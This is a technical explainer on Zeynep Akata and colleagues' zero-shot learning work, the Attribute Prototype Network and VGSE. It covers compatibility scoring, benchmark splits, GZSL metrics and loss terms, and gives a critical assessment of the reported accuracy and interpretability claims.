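# The Attribute Prototype Network and VGSE: Zeynep Akata's work on visually grounded zero-shot learning

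## Recognizing classes that have no training images

Zero-shot learning (ZSL) is the computer vision problem of classifying images from classes that have no training images, using descriptions of those classes instead. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of 150 other bird species might have to recognize the Scott Oriole, a bird with a black crown and a yellow belly. Those 150 species are the seen classes, and the oriole is an unseen class. The classifier is given a list of scores for the oriole, one for each of several hundred nameable visual properties, called attributes. The scores are high for "black crown" and "yellow belly" and low for "yellow crown". This list, written as a vector, is the oriole's class embedding. Every class, seen or unseen, has an embedding based on the same attributes, so what the classifier learned about yellow bellies on other birds can help it recognize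 the oriole.

Wenjia Xu, Yongqin Xian, Jiuniu Wang, Bernt Schiele and Zeynep Akata published two methods for recognizing classes that have no training images. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) introduced the Attribute Prototype Network (APN), which learns to locate the described attributes in an image. The extended journal version, *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (International Journal of Computer Vision, 2022), also covers classes with a handful of training images. *VGSE* (CVPR 2022) builds the class descriptions themselves from image patches, without human annotation of attributes. Xu is the first author and Akata the last on all three papers. Both methods are based on a scoring rule from Akata's earlier work.

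### The compatibility score

The most popular method before that work, Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), trained a separate classifier for each attribute and then combined their outputs into a score for each class. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, replaced the two steps with one. Their method, Attribute Label Embedding (ALE), computes how well an image x fits a class y:

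F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is the image features, the numbers that describe the image, and φ(y) is the class embedding. W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per image feature and one column per attribute. Multiplying the image features by W projects the image into attribute space, giving a list with one number per attribute, like the class embedding. The compatibility score is the dot product of these two lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

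A toy example with invented numbers has three attributes and two unseen classes, the oriole and a warbler that has a yellow crown and belly.

| | Yellow belly | Black crown | Yellow crown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected image | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
| Scott Oriole | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.35 |
| Warbler | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The oriole's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 1.35. The belly contributes 0.72 to both classes' scores, so the crown determines which class scores higher.

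Training fits W on the seen classes alone. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014) describes the easiest version to follow, Structured Joint Embedding (SJE). SJE takes one training image at a time, scores it against the seen classes, and adds a fixed margin to the score of every wrong class. If a wrong class then scores highest, SJE adds a small multiple of θ(x)[φ(correct) − φ(wrong)]ᵀ to W. This moves the projections of similar images closer to the correct class's attributes and further from the wrong one's. ALE uses the same score but a different penalty, which depends on how far down the ranking the correct class is. W holds nothing specific to one class in either method, so the oriole's embedding can go into the formula after training. The APN keeps this form of score, and most of the VGSE experiments use SJE as the classifier.

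On identical image features, ALE raised accuracy on unseen bird species from DAP's 12.3% to 26.9%, and on unseen animals from 41.0% to 48.5%. But it was no better than DAP at predicting the attributes themselves. Akata and colleagues measured attribute prediction with AUC, on which guessing scores 50. Both methods scored 72.7 on the animals, and DAP led by 64.8 to 59.4 on the birds. ALE gives a projected image whatever "yellow belly" value helps to rank the classes, so that value may not accurately show whether the bird has a yellow belly. This matters for any claim that attributes explain a classifier's decision.

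The form of the class embedding also affects accuracy. A binary entry records only whether a class has an attribute, while a continuous one records how strongly. For the attribute "big", a rat, a monkey and a whale might have binary scores of 0, 0 and 1, which don't distinguish the rat from the monkey. Continuous scores of 2, 10 and 90 preserve the order of all three. With SJE, accuracy on unseen bird classes was 50.1% with continuous attributes and 37.8% with binary ones.

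### Datasets and the ImageNet overlap

Xu and colleagues test both methods on three datasets. CUB contains photographs of bird species, AWA2 of animals, and SUN of scenes such as restaurants and glaciers. CUB and SUN are fine-grained, meaning many of their classes look very similar.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes | Seen / unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | 150 / 50 |
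| AWA2 | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | 40 / 10 |
| SUN | 14,340 | 717 | 102 | 645 / 72 |

(The VGSE paper mistakenly gives AWA2 the image count of its predecessor, AWA1, which is 30,475.) Some attributes can't be seen at a single spot in an image, such as behaviour, nutrition and habitat in AWA2, or what a place is used for in SUN.

The attribute scores came from people. Ten students rated the animal classes, and their averaged votes gave the continuous values. For CUB, the attributes came from a bird field guide. Annotators marked each attribute as present or absent in each photograph, and the average over a species' photographs became its class embedding. An "unseen" species is one whose photographs the network never trains on, although people looked at photographs of it to write its description.

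The division into seen and unseen classes comes from *Zero-Shot Learning*, a benchmark study by Xian, Lampert, Schiele and Akata (2017). Their main concern was pretraining, because zero-shot methods usually take their image features from a network already trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. If one of those classes is also an "unseen" test class, the network has already trained on about a thousand labelled pictures of it. In the split then in common use, ImageNet-1K included six of AWA1's ten unseen classes (among them the chimpanzee, leopard and giant panda), one of CUB's 50 (the Indigo Bunting) and six of SUN's 72.

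Xian and colleagues drew new splits with the same numbers of classes and no overlap. ALE's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.5% on AWA2 and rose from 53.2% to 54.9% on CUB, which had little overlap to begin with. Some of the drop on AWA2 could be because the new test classes are harder, but Xian and colleagues also found that every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the rest. They tuned settings on a further group of classes held out from the seen ones, since tuning on the unseen classes would also break the rule. The new splits do not remove every risk on CUB. Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that some of its images are also in ImageNet.

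These splits remain the standard for this form of the task. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) and *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) both use them on the same three datasets. The term "zero-shot" is now also used more loosely. CLIP, an OpenAI model with jointly trained image and text encoders, classifies images without any training data from the target domain, and *Attributed Synthetic Data Generation for Zero-shot Domain-specific Image Classification* (2025) contrasts that usage with the older, strict separation of seen from unseen classes. The older benchmark is still not easy, even with CLIP's text encoders. When *CAST* (2026) combined them with ready-made image classifiers, accuracy on unseen classes was between 60% and 80% on AWA2 for most combinations, but only 22% to 36% on CUB.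 *CAST* attributes the difference to unseen animals sharing broad attributes with the seen ones, while the fine distinctions between bird species are mostly absent from the seen classes.

### Measuring accuracy with and without the seen classes

The basic measure is top-1 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the right class has the highest score. Xian and colleagues compute it separately for each class and then average over the classes. In AWA2, the horse class has 1,645 images and the mole class has 100, but both count equally toward the average.

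In plain ZSL the classifier chooses among unseen classes only, as if someone had already promised that the bird in the photograph belongs to none of the 150 familiar species. Generalized zero-shot learning (GZSL) drops the promise: a test image may come from any class, and every class is a possible answer. Results then include two accuracies, u on images of unseen classes and s on images of seen ones, and their harmonic mean:

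H = 2us / (u + s)

If accuracy is 20% on unseen classes (u) and 80% on seen classes (s), their harmonic mean H is 32%, while their ordinary average is 50%. H stays close to the lower accuracy, so a method that does well only on seen classes has a low H.

Accuracy on unseen classes drops sharply when seen classes are also possible answers. In Xian and colleagues' tests, ALE recognized 54.9% of the unseen birds when it chose only among unseen species, but 23.7% when the seen species were included. It got 62.8% of the seen birds right, which makes H 34.4. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) had found a larger drop in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, where one method's accuracy on the unseen animals of AWA1 fell from 73.4% to 0.4%. They explain that the scoring functions for seen classes give images of unseen classes scores that are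 too high because training never included such images as counterexamples.

Their remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before the scores are compared. Suppose we add a third class to the toy case, another oriole that did have training photographs, with the class embedding (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). For the same image it scores 1.45 and beats the Scott Oriole's 1.35. With γ = 0.2 its score falls to 1.25, so the Scott Oriole, the correct class, scores highest. A very large γ rules out the seen classes, which gives plain ZSL, and a very large negative γ rules out the unseen ones. Raising γ between these extremes lowers accuracy on seen classes and raises it on unseen ones.

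H therefore depends on the choice of γ as well as on what the network has learned, so comparing a calibrated method with an uncalibrated one partly compares their calibration. To avoid this, Chao and colleagues proposed plotting the two accuracies for all values of γ and measuring the area under the curve. The APN and VGSE papers report u, s and H.

### Two weaknesses in the scheme

The APN addresses a problem on the image side, which arises because some attributes nearly always occur together in the training images. The Yellow Warbler, for example, has both a yellow crown and a yellow belly. A network trained on many such birds can predict a yellow crown from a yellow belly without using the head region, and this shortcut causes few errors on the seen classes. It can fail on the Scott Oriole, which has a black crown and a yellow belly, a combination absent from the training images in Xu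 and colleagues' example. In the toy case, the shortcut might change the projected image from (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.3, 0.7). The oriole then scores 0.99 and the warbler 1.35, so the classifier picks the wrong class even though the oriole's class embedding is correct. The APN tries to prevent this by predicting each attribute from a single location in the image and adding a training penalty that discourages the network from using the same features for attributes of different body parts.

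VGSE addresses the class embeddings, which take a lot of work to make well. Experts first have to choose the attributes, and annotators then have to label each image or class. For CUB, 312 attributes on 11,788 images come to nearly 3.7 million labels, and each new dataset requires the same work again.

A substitute that needs no annotation is word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from a large body of text. In one common version, a small neural network is trained to predict the words around a given word, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The vector for a class name can then serve as the class embedding. But similarity in text is a poor guide to visual similarity. Xu and colleagues point out that "sheep" often appears in the same articles as "dog", although a sheep looks more like a deer.

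With SJE as the classifier, they measured 62.8% accuracy on AWA2's unseen classes from human attributes and 53.7% from word2vec. On CUB, the figures were 56.4% and 14.4%. Encyclopedia text evidently contains enough information to distinguish broad kinds of animal, but far too little to distinguish one sparrow species from another. Preparing the text carefully can help. In 2014, Akata and colleagues reached 28.4% on CUB with word2vec after replacing each bird's name throughout Wikipedia with a unique one, such as its scientific name, though they used an older split and different image features. Human attributes still scored 50.1% in that experiment.

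Chao and colleagues built idealized class embeddings from the visual features of the classes themselves, including the unseen ones, and found that existing methods performed far below what these embeddings allowed. They concluded that better class embeddings were vital to generalized zero-shot learning. Their idealized embeddings need images of the unseen classes, which a zero-shot method may not use. VGSE instead gets its visual information from the seen classes, by grouping similar patches of their images. It still uses word2vec to guide how it learns these groups and to estimate how an unseen class relates to the seen ones.

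## Training the Attribute Prototype Network and classifying with it

The APN has two modules that use the same image features. The base module scores the classes much as ALE does, while the prototype module predicts each attribute from a single place in the image. Training adjusts both modules together with the network that computes the features. Training the prototype module to predict an attribute such as a yellow belly can therefore change the features that the base module uses.

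### The feature grid and the base module

Xu and colleagues start from ResNet101, a 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. For an image x, it produces an h × w grid of vectors. The vector fᵢⱼ(x) at row i and column j describes that region of the image. Each entry is a channel, and every location has the same C channels.

The base module averages the vectors over all locations:

g(x) = (1 / hw) Σ fᵢⱼ(x)

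It then computes the compatibility score, with a learned matrix V in the role that W has in ALE:

s(x, y) = g(x)ᵀ V φ(y)

The classification loss converts the scores of the seen classes into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class y:

Classification loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′)) ]

The sum runs over all seen classes y′. With only two seen classes, scores of 2 for the correct class and 1 for the other give the correct class a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. Widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 3 raises the probability to 95% and cuts the loss to 0.05. Training lowers this loss by adjusting both V and ResNet101. Because ResNet101 is already pretrained, training it further on the target dataset is called fine-tuning.

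### Predicting each attribute from one location

The average g(x) does not record where in the image a feature occurred. The prototype module goes back to the grid. For each attribute k it learns an attribute prototype pₖ, a vector with one weight per channel, and takes its dot product with the features at every location. The results form the attribute's similarity map Mᵏ, and the highest value in the map is the predicted attribute âₖ:

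Mᵏᵢⱼ = pₖ · fᵢⱼ(x)

âₖ = max Mᵏᵢⱼ

Suppose the grid is 2 × 2 with two channels, and the prototype for "yellow belly" is (0.5, 0.5). Invented features give the following map.

| Location | Features | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 |
| Top right | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Bottom right | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.35 |

The predicted value is 0.80. The regression loss compares it with the value in the class embedding, and adds up the squared errors over all attributes:

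Regression loss = Σ (âₖ − φₖ(y))²

If the species has a score of 0.9 for "yellow belly", this attribute adds (0.80 − 0.90)² = 0.01 to the loss. To reduce the error, training changes the prototype and the features at the bottom left. The other three locations have no effect on the maximum, so this loss does not change their features. An average over the map would have predicted 0.39 and spread the correction over all four locations. Xu and colleagues also tried plain and weighted averages, but the maximum worked best.

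The training data doesn't mark where the belly is. All images of a class also share the same target, whatever each photograph shows. Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZeroDiff++* that every fox image in AWA2 comes with the attributes "red" and "white", which is wrong for a white fox.

### Keeping attributes apart

The regression loss does not rule out the shortcut that the APN is meant to prevent: the prototype for "yellow crown" can match belly features and still predict the right value on most seen classes. The decorrelation loss therefore acts on the prototypes themselves. It relies on a division of the attributes into groups, which people defined:

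Decorrelation loss = Σ ‖P(S, c)‖, summed over all groups S and channels c

P(S, c) is the list of weights that the prototypes in group S have on channel c, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two attributes have weights of 3 and 4 on the same channel. The penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they belong to the same group, and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different groups, because each group's penalty is computed separately and then added. Adding the second attribute to the first therefore raises the penalty by only 2 within a group but by 4 across groups, so related attributes tend to share channels.

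Xu and colleagues describe the groups as competing for features, but the pressure is indirect. A group's penalty for using a channel doesn't depend on the other groups' weights, so two groups can both keep a channel that is useful enough to both. The loss mainly removes channels that are of little use to a group.

The choice of groups also limits what the loss can separate. Of the three datasets, only CUB has separate groups for different body parts. It has seven of these and one group for everything else, such as size and overall shape. Xu and colleagues give "yellow forehead" and "yellow crown" as an example of attributes that networks confuse, but both are in the head group, so the loss encourages them to share channels. AWA2 has nine groups, including colour, nutrition and habitat, and puts all 17 body-part attributes, from tails to tusks, in one group. SUN has four groups: functions,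 materials, surface properties and spatial layout.

The last term, the compactness loss, penalizes high similarity far from the map's peak. It multiplies each value by the squared distance from the peak, which lies at row i* and column j*:

Compactness loss = Σ Mᵏᵢⱼ [(i − i*)² + (j − j*)²]

The sum runs over all attributes and locations. In the toy map, the top left and bottom right are one step from the peak and the top right is diagonal to it, so the loss is 0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.00. In the 2022 version, Xu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of attributes times the number of locations, which gives 0.25 here.

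Training minimizes all four terms at once:

Total loss = classification + λ₁ · regression + λ₂ · decorrelation + λ₃ · compactness

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tried combinations of weights on the validation set and chose λ₁ = 1, λ₂ between 0.05 and 0.1 depending on the dataset, and λ₃ = 0.2.

### Choosing a class

After training, the base module alone scores the classes. In plain ZSL, the prediction is the unseen class y with the highest value of

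g(x)ᵀ V φ(y)

This formula does not use the prototypes, similarity maps or predicted attributes. They affect the chosen class only through their earlier effect on ResNet101's features, so a similarity map is a separate output from the classification. For GZSL, the APN adds calibrated stacking to the same formula. In the 2020 paper, the constant γ is 0.7 on CUB and SUN and 0.9 on AWA2, again tuned on held-out data.

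The 2022 paper adds a zoom-in module, which brings the maps into the prediction indirectly. From each attribute group, it takes the map of the attribute with the highest predicted value, and adds these maps together. It keeps the locations whose total is at least the average, draws the smallest box around them and crops the original image to that box. If the toy map were the total, its average would be 0.39, and only the bottom left quarter would remain. The cropped image x̃ then goes through the same ResNet101 and the same matrix V, and the two scores are added:

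s(x, y) = g(x)ᵀ V φ(y) + g(x̃)ᵀ V φ(y)

This sum replaces the single score in both training and prediction. The module adds no learned weights, but every image now passes through ResNet101 twice. Computation rises from 7.9 to 15.7 GMac (billions of multiply-and-add operations) and memory use from 5,216 to 9,052 MiB. Training on CUB takes only 48 minutes on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

### What each step adds

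Xu and colleagues measured plain ZSL accuracy as they added the parts one at a time.

| | CUB | AWA2 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base module only | 70.0 | 64.9 | 60.0 |
| + prototypes with regression loss | 71.5 | 66.3 | 60.9 |
| + decorrelation loss | 71.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 |
| + compactness loss | 72.0 | 68.4 | 61.6 |
| + zoom-in module | 75.0 | 69.9 | 61.5 |

The base module alone scores far above ALE's 54.9% on CUB with fixed image features. The prototype module and its three losses add 2.0 points on CUB, 3.5 on AWA2 and 1.6 on SUN. The decorrelation loss, which targets the problem that motivated the APN, accounts for only 0.3 points on CUB, though it improves localization much more. CUB's 50 unseen classes have about 59 images each, so 0.3 points is roughly nine images out of 2,950. The table has one figure per step, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference that small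 could be chance.

On CUB, cropping the image adds 3.0 points, more than everything in the prototype module. Some of that gain may come from changes in training, however. The first four rows are identical to those in the 2020 paper, but by 2022 Xu and colleagues were using a different optimization algorithm, a much lower learning rate and different loss weights. If they reused the old rows without retraining, the gain attributed to cropping also includes the effect of those changes.

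They give two reasons for the small gain on SUN. Many of its attributes are global or abstract, such as "socializing" or "stressful", and have no particular location for a prototype to match. Scenes also lack a main object that could be cropped out of its background. For example, the mountains, snow and sky in a glacier scene all help to identify it.

### Comparisons with other methods

The GZSL results in the 2020 paper exaggerate the APN's advantage over AREN, an earlier method that also learns to focus on image regions, because the APN had calibrated stacking and AREN did not. On CUB, the paper reports an H of 67.2 for the APN and 52.1 for AREN. When Xu and colleagues added calibrated stacking to AREN in 2022, its accuracy on unseen birds rose from 38.9% to 63.2%, its accuracy on seen birds fell from 78.7% to 69.0%, and its H rose to 66.0. That reduces the APN's lead from 15.1 points to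 1.2, or to 3.4 with the zoom-in module. On AWA2, calibration raised AREN's H from 26.7 to 64.7, just below the original APN's 65.5. *Mutually Causal Semantic Distillation Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists AREN's uncalibrated H of 52.1 on CUB.

Xu and colleagues also gave the APN's averaged features g(x) to other methods, most of which are generative. A generative method learns to synthesize image features from a class embedding, then trains an ordinary classifier on synthetic features of the unseen classes. In the 2020 supplement, using the APN's features raised CVC's accuracy on CUB from 54.4% to 71.0%. The 54.4% came from the features of a ResNet101 that had not been trained on CUB, while the APN had been trained on all the seen classes. When Xu and colleagues reran CVC in 2022 with ordinary fine-tuned features, it scored 70.0%, so fine-tuning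 accounts for 15.6 of the 16.6 points gained and the APN for the other 1.0.

The same three steps give a different pattern on AWA2, where CVC scores 71.1% with standard features, 64.6% with fine-tuned ones and 71.2% with the APN's. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers accuracy here, and the APN's features only bring it back to its original level.

The fairest test of the APN's features is to compare them with fine-tuned features. The 2022 paper includes this comparison for four methods in plain ZSL, with the fine-tuned result first in each pair.

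| Method | CUB | AWA2 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABP | 70.7 → 73.2 | 68.5 → 73.9 | 62.6 → 63.4 |
| CVC | 70.0 → 71.0 | 64.6 → 71.2 | 61.0 → 60.6 |
| f-VAEGAN-D2 | 72.9 → 73.9 | 70.3 → 73.4 | 65.6 → 65.9 |
| TF-VAEGAN | 74.3 → 74.7 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 |

The APN's features help in eleven of twelve cases, but the gain on CUB and SUN is usually a point or less. The strongest method, TF-VAEGAN, gains the least on CUB and AWA2.

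The highest H on SUN in the 2022 paper, 56.7, needs more caution. It comes from combining the APN's features with a generative method called GDAN, whose accuracy on seen scenes is 89.9%, while no other method in the table exceeds 45.2%. If GDAN's seen accuracy were 45.2% and its unseen accuracy stayed at 41.4%, H would be 43.2, slightly below the 43.8 that f-VAEGAN-D2 reaches with the APN's features. GDAN also has a seen accuracy of 89.9% without the APN, so the APN is not the cause of the high figure. The GDAN baseline is also uncertain, because the 2020 supplement lists its AWA2 and SUN figures under standard features, and the 2022 paper lists the same figures under fine-tuned features.

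### A few training images, or no attributes

In few-shot learning, each new class has a few labelled images. The APN's features help most on AWA2. With one image per new class, they raise TF-VAEGAN's accuracy from 77.3% to 87.2%, and with ten images from 89.8% to 96.0%. On CUB, f-VAEGAN-D2 improves from 76.1% to 77.8% with one image. On SUN, the one-image results barely change, but with five images TF-VAEGAN improves from 68.9% to 74.1%.

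Xu and colleagues also train the APN on word2vec embeddings, with one prototype for each of the 300 dimensions. They leave out the decorrelation loss because these dimensions have no meaningful groups. Zero-shot accuracy is 59.6% on AWA2, 27.7% on CUB and 32.1% on SUN. This beats SJE with word2vec on all three datasets, but on CUB it is less than half the APN's accuracy with human attributes. The word2vec version also works on ImageNet, which has no attribute annotation. With 389 training classes and 611 new ones, it raises f-VAEGAN-D2's top-five accuracy from 60.1% to 61.7% when each new class has one training image.

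### The APN in recent benchmark tables

Researchers still list the APN as a baseline, sometimes paired with other class embeddings. *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (2026), for example, includes a row for the APN with VGSE. Newer methods outperform it, some with the same ResNet101 backbone (the network that supplies the image features). Chen and colleagues reach 78.5% on CUB with MSDN++, which doesn't fine-tune ResNet101. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, reach 81.5% with Mg-MRN, which combines features from several depths of the network.

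Both methods keep a form of the attribute regression loss. When Wang and colleagues added it to their baseline, results improved by 0.4 points on CUB and AWA2 but fell by 0.1 on SUN. Their table lists the APN twice on CUB, once with the 2020 accuracy of 72.0% and once with 75.6%, a figure that matches neither of Xu and colleagues' papers.

Other recent methods replace ResNet101 with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information among them. One of these, ACR, from *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations*, scores 80.9% on CUB. ACR learns which patches to use for each attribute, whereas the APN predicts attributes using a maximum. The paper argues that a few misleading patches can dominate the maximum when patches are small and numerous.

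| Method | Backbone | CUB, plain ZSL | CUB, H | AWA2, H | SUN, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APN (2020) | ResNet101 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 37.6 |
| APN (2022) | ResNet101 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 37.5 |
| Mg-MRN (2025) | ResNet101 | 81.5 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 40.1 |
| ACR (2025) | ViT | 80.9 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 55.1 |
| MSDN++ (2026) | ResNet101 | 78.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 42.1 |
| ZeroDiff++ (2026) | ResNet101 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 92.3 | 69.6 |

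It is hard to say how much of ACR's lead comes from the backbone. In conventional ZSL, a plain ViT with an attribute layer scores 76.8% on CUB, above the APN, but 61.4% on AWA2, well below it. In *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (2026), moving one method from a convolutional network to a ViT raised its score by about 12 points on AWA2 and SUN but lowered it by 0.36 on CUB.

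ZeroDiff++ uses the same backbone as the APN but works under different conditions. Ye and colleagues adapted their generator on the unlabeled test images and described CUB's classes with 1,024 numbers derived from text instead of the 312 attributes. They also fine-tuned their own features and reran older generative methods on them. In their tests, f-CLSWGAN, a method from 2018, scored 84.5% on CUB, compared with 57.3% in Xu and colleagues' 2022 table.

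## Checking whether the attribute maps explain the decisions

Xu and colleagues make claims of different strengths about the similarity maps. In both papers, they credit attribute localization with "a certain level of interpretability". In the 2020 paper's broader impact statement, they add that they "strengthen the interpretability of the inference process" by highlighting attributes in the image. Their strongest claim, in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, is that the ability to localize all attributes and parts is "essential in building trustworthy" zero-shot models.

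Suppose the APN labels a photograph as a Scott Oriole, and its map for "yellow belly" has a bright spot. The map explains the decision only if the spot is on the belly, the map responds to yellow bellies in particular (not to any belly or anything yellow), and the class score depends on the map. Each condition needs its own test, because a map can highlight the right part and track the right attribute without affecting the chosen class.

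### Whether the map falls on the right part

CUB comes with a marked point for each visible body part, which makes it possible to score the maps. Xu and colleagues use PCP, the percentage of correctly localized parts. The supplement to the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues gives the procedure:

1. Take a subgroup of attributes for one body part, such as the 15 breast colours, and pick the attribute with the highest predicted value. Its map is the one to test.
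2. Draw the correct box around the marked point. Its width and height are a quarter of those of the annotated box around the whole bird.
3. Draw a predicted box of the same size wherever it captures the highest total similarity on the map.
4. Count the map as correct if the two boxes overlap "sufficiently". The supplement gives no threshold. For wings and legs, a match with either one of the pair is enough.

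Each part's score is an average over its subgroups, and the mean covers six parts, excluding the tail. The size of the predicted box is based on the annotated bird, so the APN only determines its position. PCP also doesn't measure whether the attribute is correct. If the APN misclassifies a yellow breast as black, the "black breast" map still counts as correct if it falls on the breast.

The base module has no prototypes, so Xu and colleagues draw its maps with class activation mapping (CAM). This method takes the weights that the matrix V assigns to an attribute, here called vₖ, and applies them at every location:

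CAMᵏᵢⱼ = vₖ · fᵢⱼ(x)

| PCP on CUB | Breast | Belly | Back | Head | Wing | Leg | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base module with CAM | 40.3 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 24.2 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| + prototypes with regression loss | 41.6 | 43.6 | 25.2 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| + decorrelation loss | 60.4 | 52.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| + compactness loss | 63.1 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
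| + zoom-in module | 67.8 | 55.9 | 29.4 | 68.7 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| SPDA-CNN, trained on part labels | 67.5 | 63.2 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 64.8 | 79.7 | 73.6 |

The mean rises by 22.7 points in total, and 13.8 of them come with the decorrelation loss, which uses the body-part groups. These groups specify which attributes describe the belly, for example, but not where the belly is in an image, and this information seems to matter most. Without this loss, predicting each attribute from a single location, the central idea of the prototype module, adds only 4.5 points.

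The back barely improves, perhaps partly because of its labels. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) left CUB's back and tail attributes out of its experiments because they were too noisy.

The 2020 paper also reports a mean of 79.2% for the APN against 61.5% for SGMA, an earlier zero-shot method that learns to attend to bird parts without part labels. These figures use much larger boxes, 1/√2 (about 71%) of the bird's width and height, so each covers half the area of the box around the bird instead of a sixteenth. A small predicted box that is off by a quarter of the bird's width misses the true box entirely, while a large one still covers 65% of it. With the larger boxes, the APN's score on the back rises from 30.5% to 72.1%. SGMA's mean covers only the head and legs, where the APN averages 78.4%. The APN therefore localizes better than SGMA, but the large boxes make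 it look much more precise than it is.

AWA2 and SUN have no part annotations, so for the 2022 paper Xu and colleagues asked ten computer science students to judge the maps. In one study, the students compared two maps for the same attribute and image and chose the one that covered the attribute more accurately. The researchers sampled 50 APN maps for 20 visual attributes and paired them with maps of the base module, drawn with either CAM or Grad-CAM, a related method that gets its weights from gradients. Five students judged each pairing. They preferred the APN's map to CAM's in 76.0% of cases and to Grad-CAM's in 74.4%.

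The other study tested whether people could tell which attribute a map represented. Students saw three maps for one attribute and chose between that attribute and a similar one that was also present in the images. They chose correctly 89.0% of the time with the APN's maps, 55.0% with CAM's and 60.0% with Grad-CAM's. Guessing would give 50%. Five students answered 20 questions for each method.

These differences are large, even for such small studies. But a preference for one map over another doesn't show that the preferred map is accurate, and neither study tested whether the maps were related to the predicted class.

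### Whether it tracks the named attribute

A NeurIPS reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper asked whether the APN learns "black back", or only "black" or "back". PCP cannot test this, because a map that responds to backs of any colour would score just as well. The reviewer suggested showing maps of the same image for attributes that differ in only one respect, such as "black back", "yellow back" and "black breast".

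Xu and colleagues replied with two such examples. On one image, the APN separated "white head", "black head" and "black belly", and on the other "yellow belly", "white leg" and "white belly". They also reported that, on test images from unseen classes, the APN correctly predicted whether an attribute was present 87% of the time, compared with 82% for an ordinary network trained to predict attributes without prototypes. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the score to accept.

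The 87% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of CUB's 312 attributes are absent from any one photograph. The attributes fall into 28 subgroups, such as breast colour and bill shape. If an annotator marks one attribute in each subgroup, the other 284 are absent, and a program that always outputs "absent" is right 91% of the time. This estimate is based on the structure of the list, and it would be lower if annotators marked several colours for one part, but they would have to mark about 41 attributes per photograph to lower it to 87%. The APN is therefore probably no more accurate than a program that doesn't use the image, and the baseline is probably less accurate than such a program.

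The APN may still recognize attributes well. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a model that finds most of the attributes in a photograph and adds some false ones can easily score lower than one that finds none. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* therefore evaluates models on CUB with average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the images that have an attribute above those that don't.

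Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show how much accuracy can overstate a model's performance. They tested two concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes first and then use them to predict the class. Using 112 of CUB's attributes, labelled image by image, both models were right about 80% of the time, but their AUC was only 64 and 67, compared with 50 for guessing.

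The published APN paper reports 86.7% on unseen classes and 86.8% on seen ones, compared with the 90% given for seen classes in the reply. The paper omits the baseline. The close match between seen and unseen classes is also weak evidence, since always answering "absent" would produce a close match too.

Xu and colleagues report that the APN still sometimes confuses a white belly with a white breast, or a yellow belly with a yellow breast, even though belly and breast belong to different groups, which the decorrelation loss should keep apart. When the APN took one bird's black breast for a multi-coloured one, the map highlighted its black and white wing. On AWA2, the map for "stripes" highlighted the bars of a rat's cage and the ripples around a killer whale. On SUN, the APN took a tent for cloth and a white aeroplane for a cloud. In these cases the maps do track something visible, and they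 help identify what the APN has confused. However, the AWA2 and SUN examples in the 2020 supplement come from the images with the highest predicted value for each attribute, so they don't show how the maps perform on typical images.

### Whether the class decision depends on it

The 2020 model doesn't use the attribute maps to choose a class, so replacing every prototype with random numbers after training wouldn't change its prediction for any photograph.

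The APN in fact computes two values for each attribute. One is the peak of the similarity map, which comes from the prototype. The other comes from the matrix V, and only this one enters the class score. It equals the average of the CAM map over all locations, so the class score can be written as

s(x, y) = Σ φₖ(y) · average(CAMᵏ), summed over all attributes k

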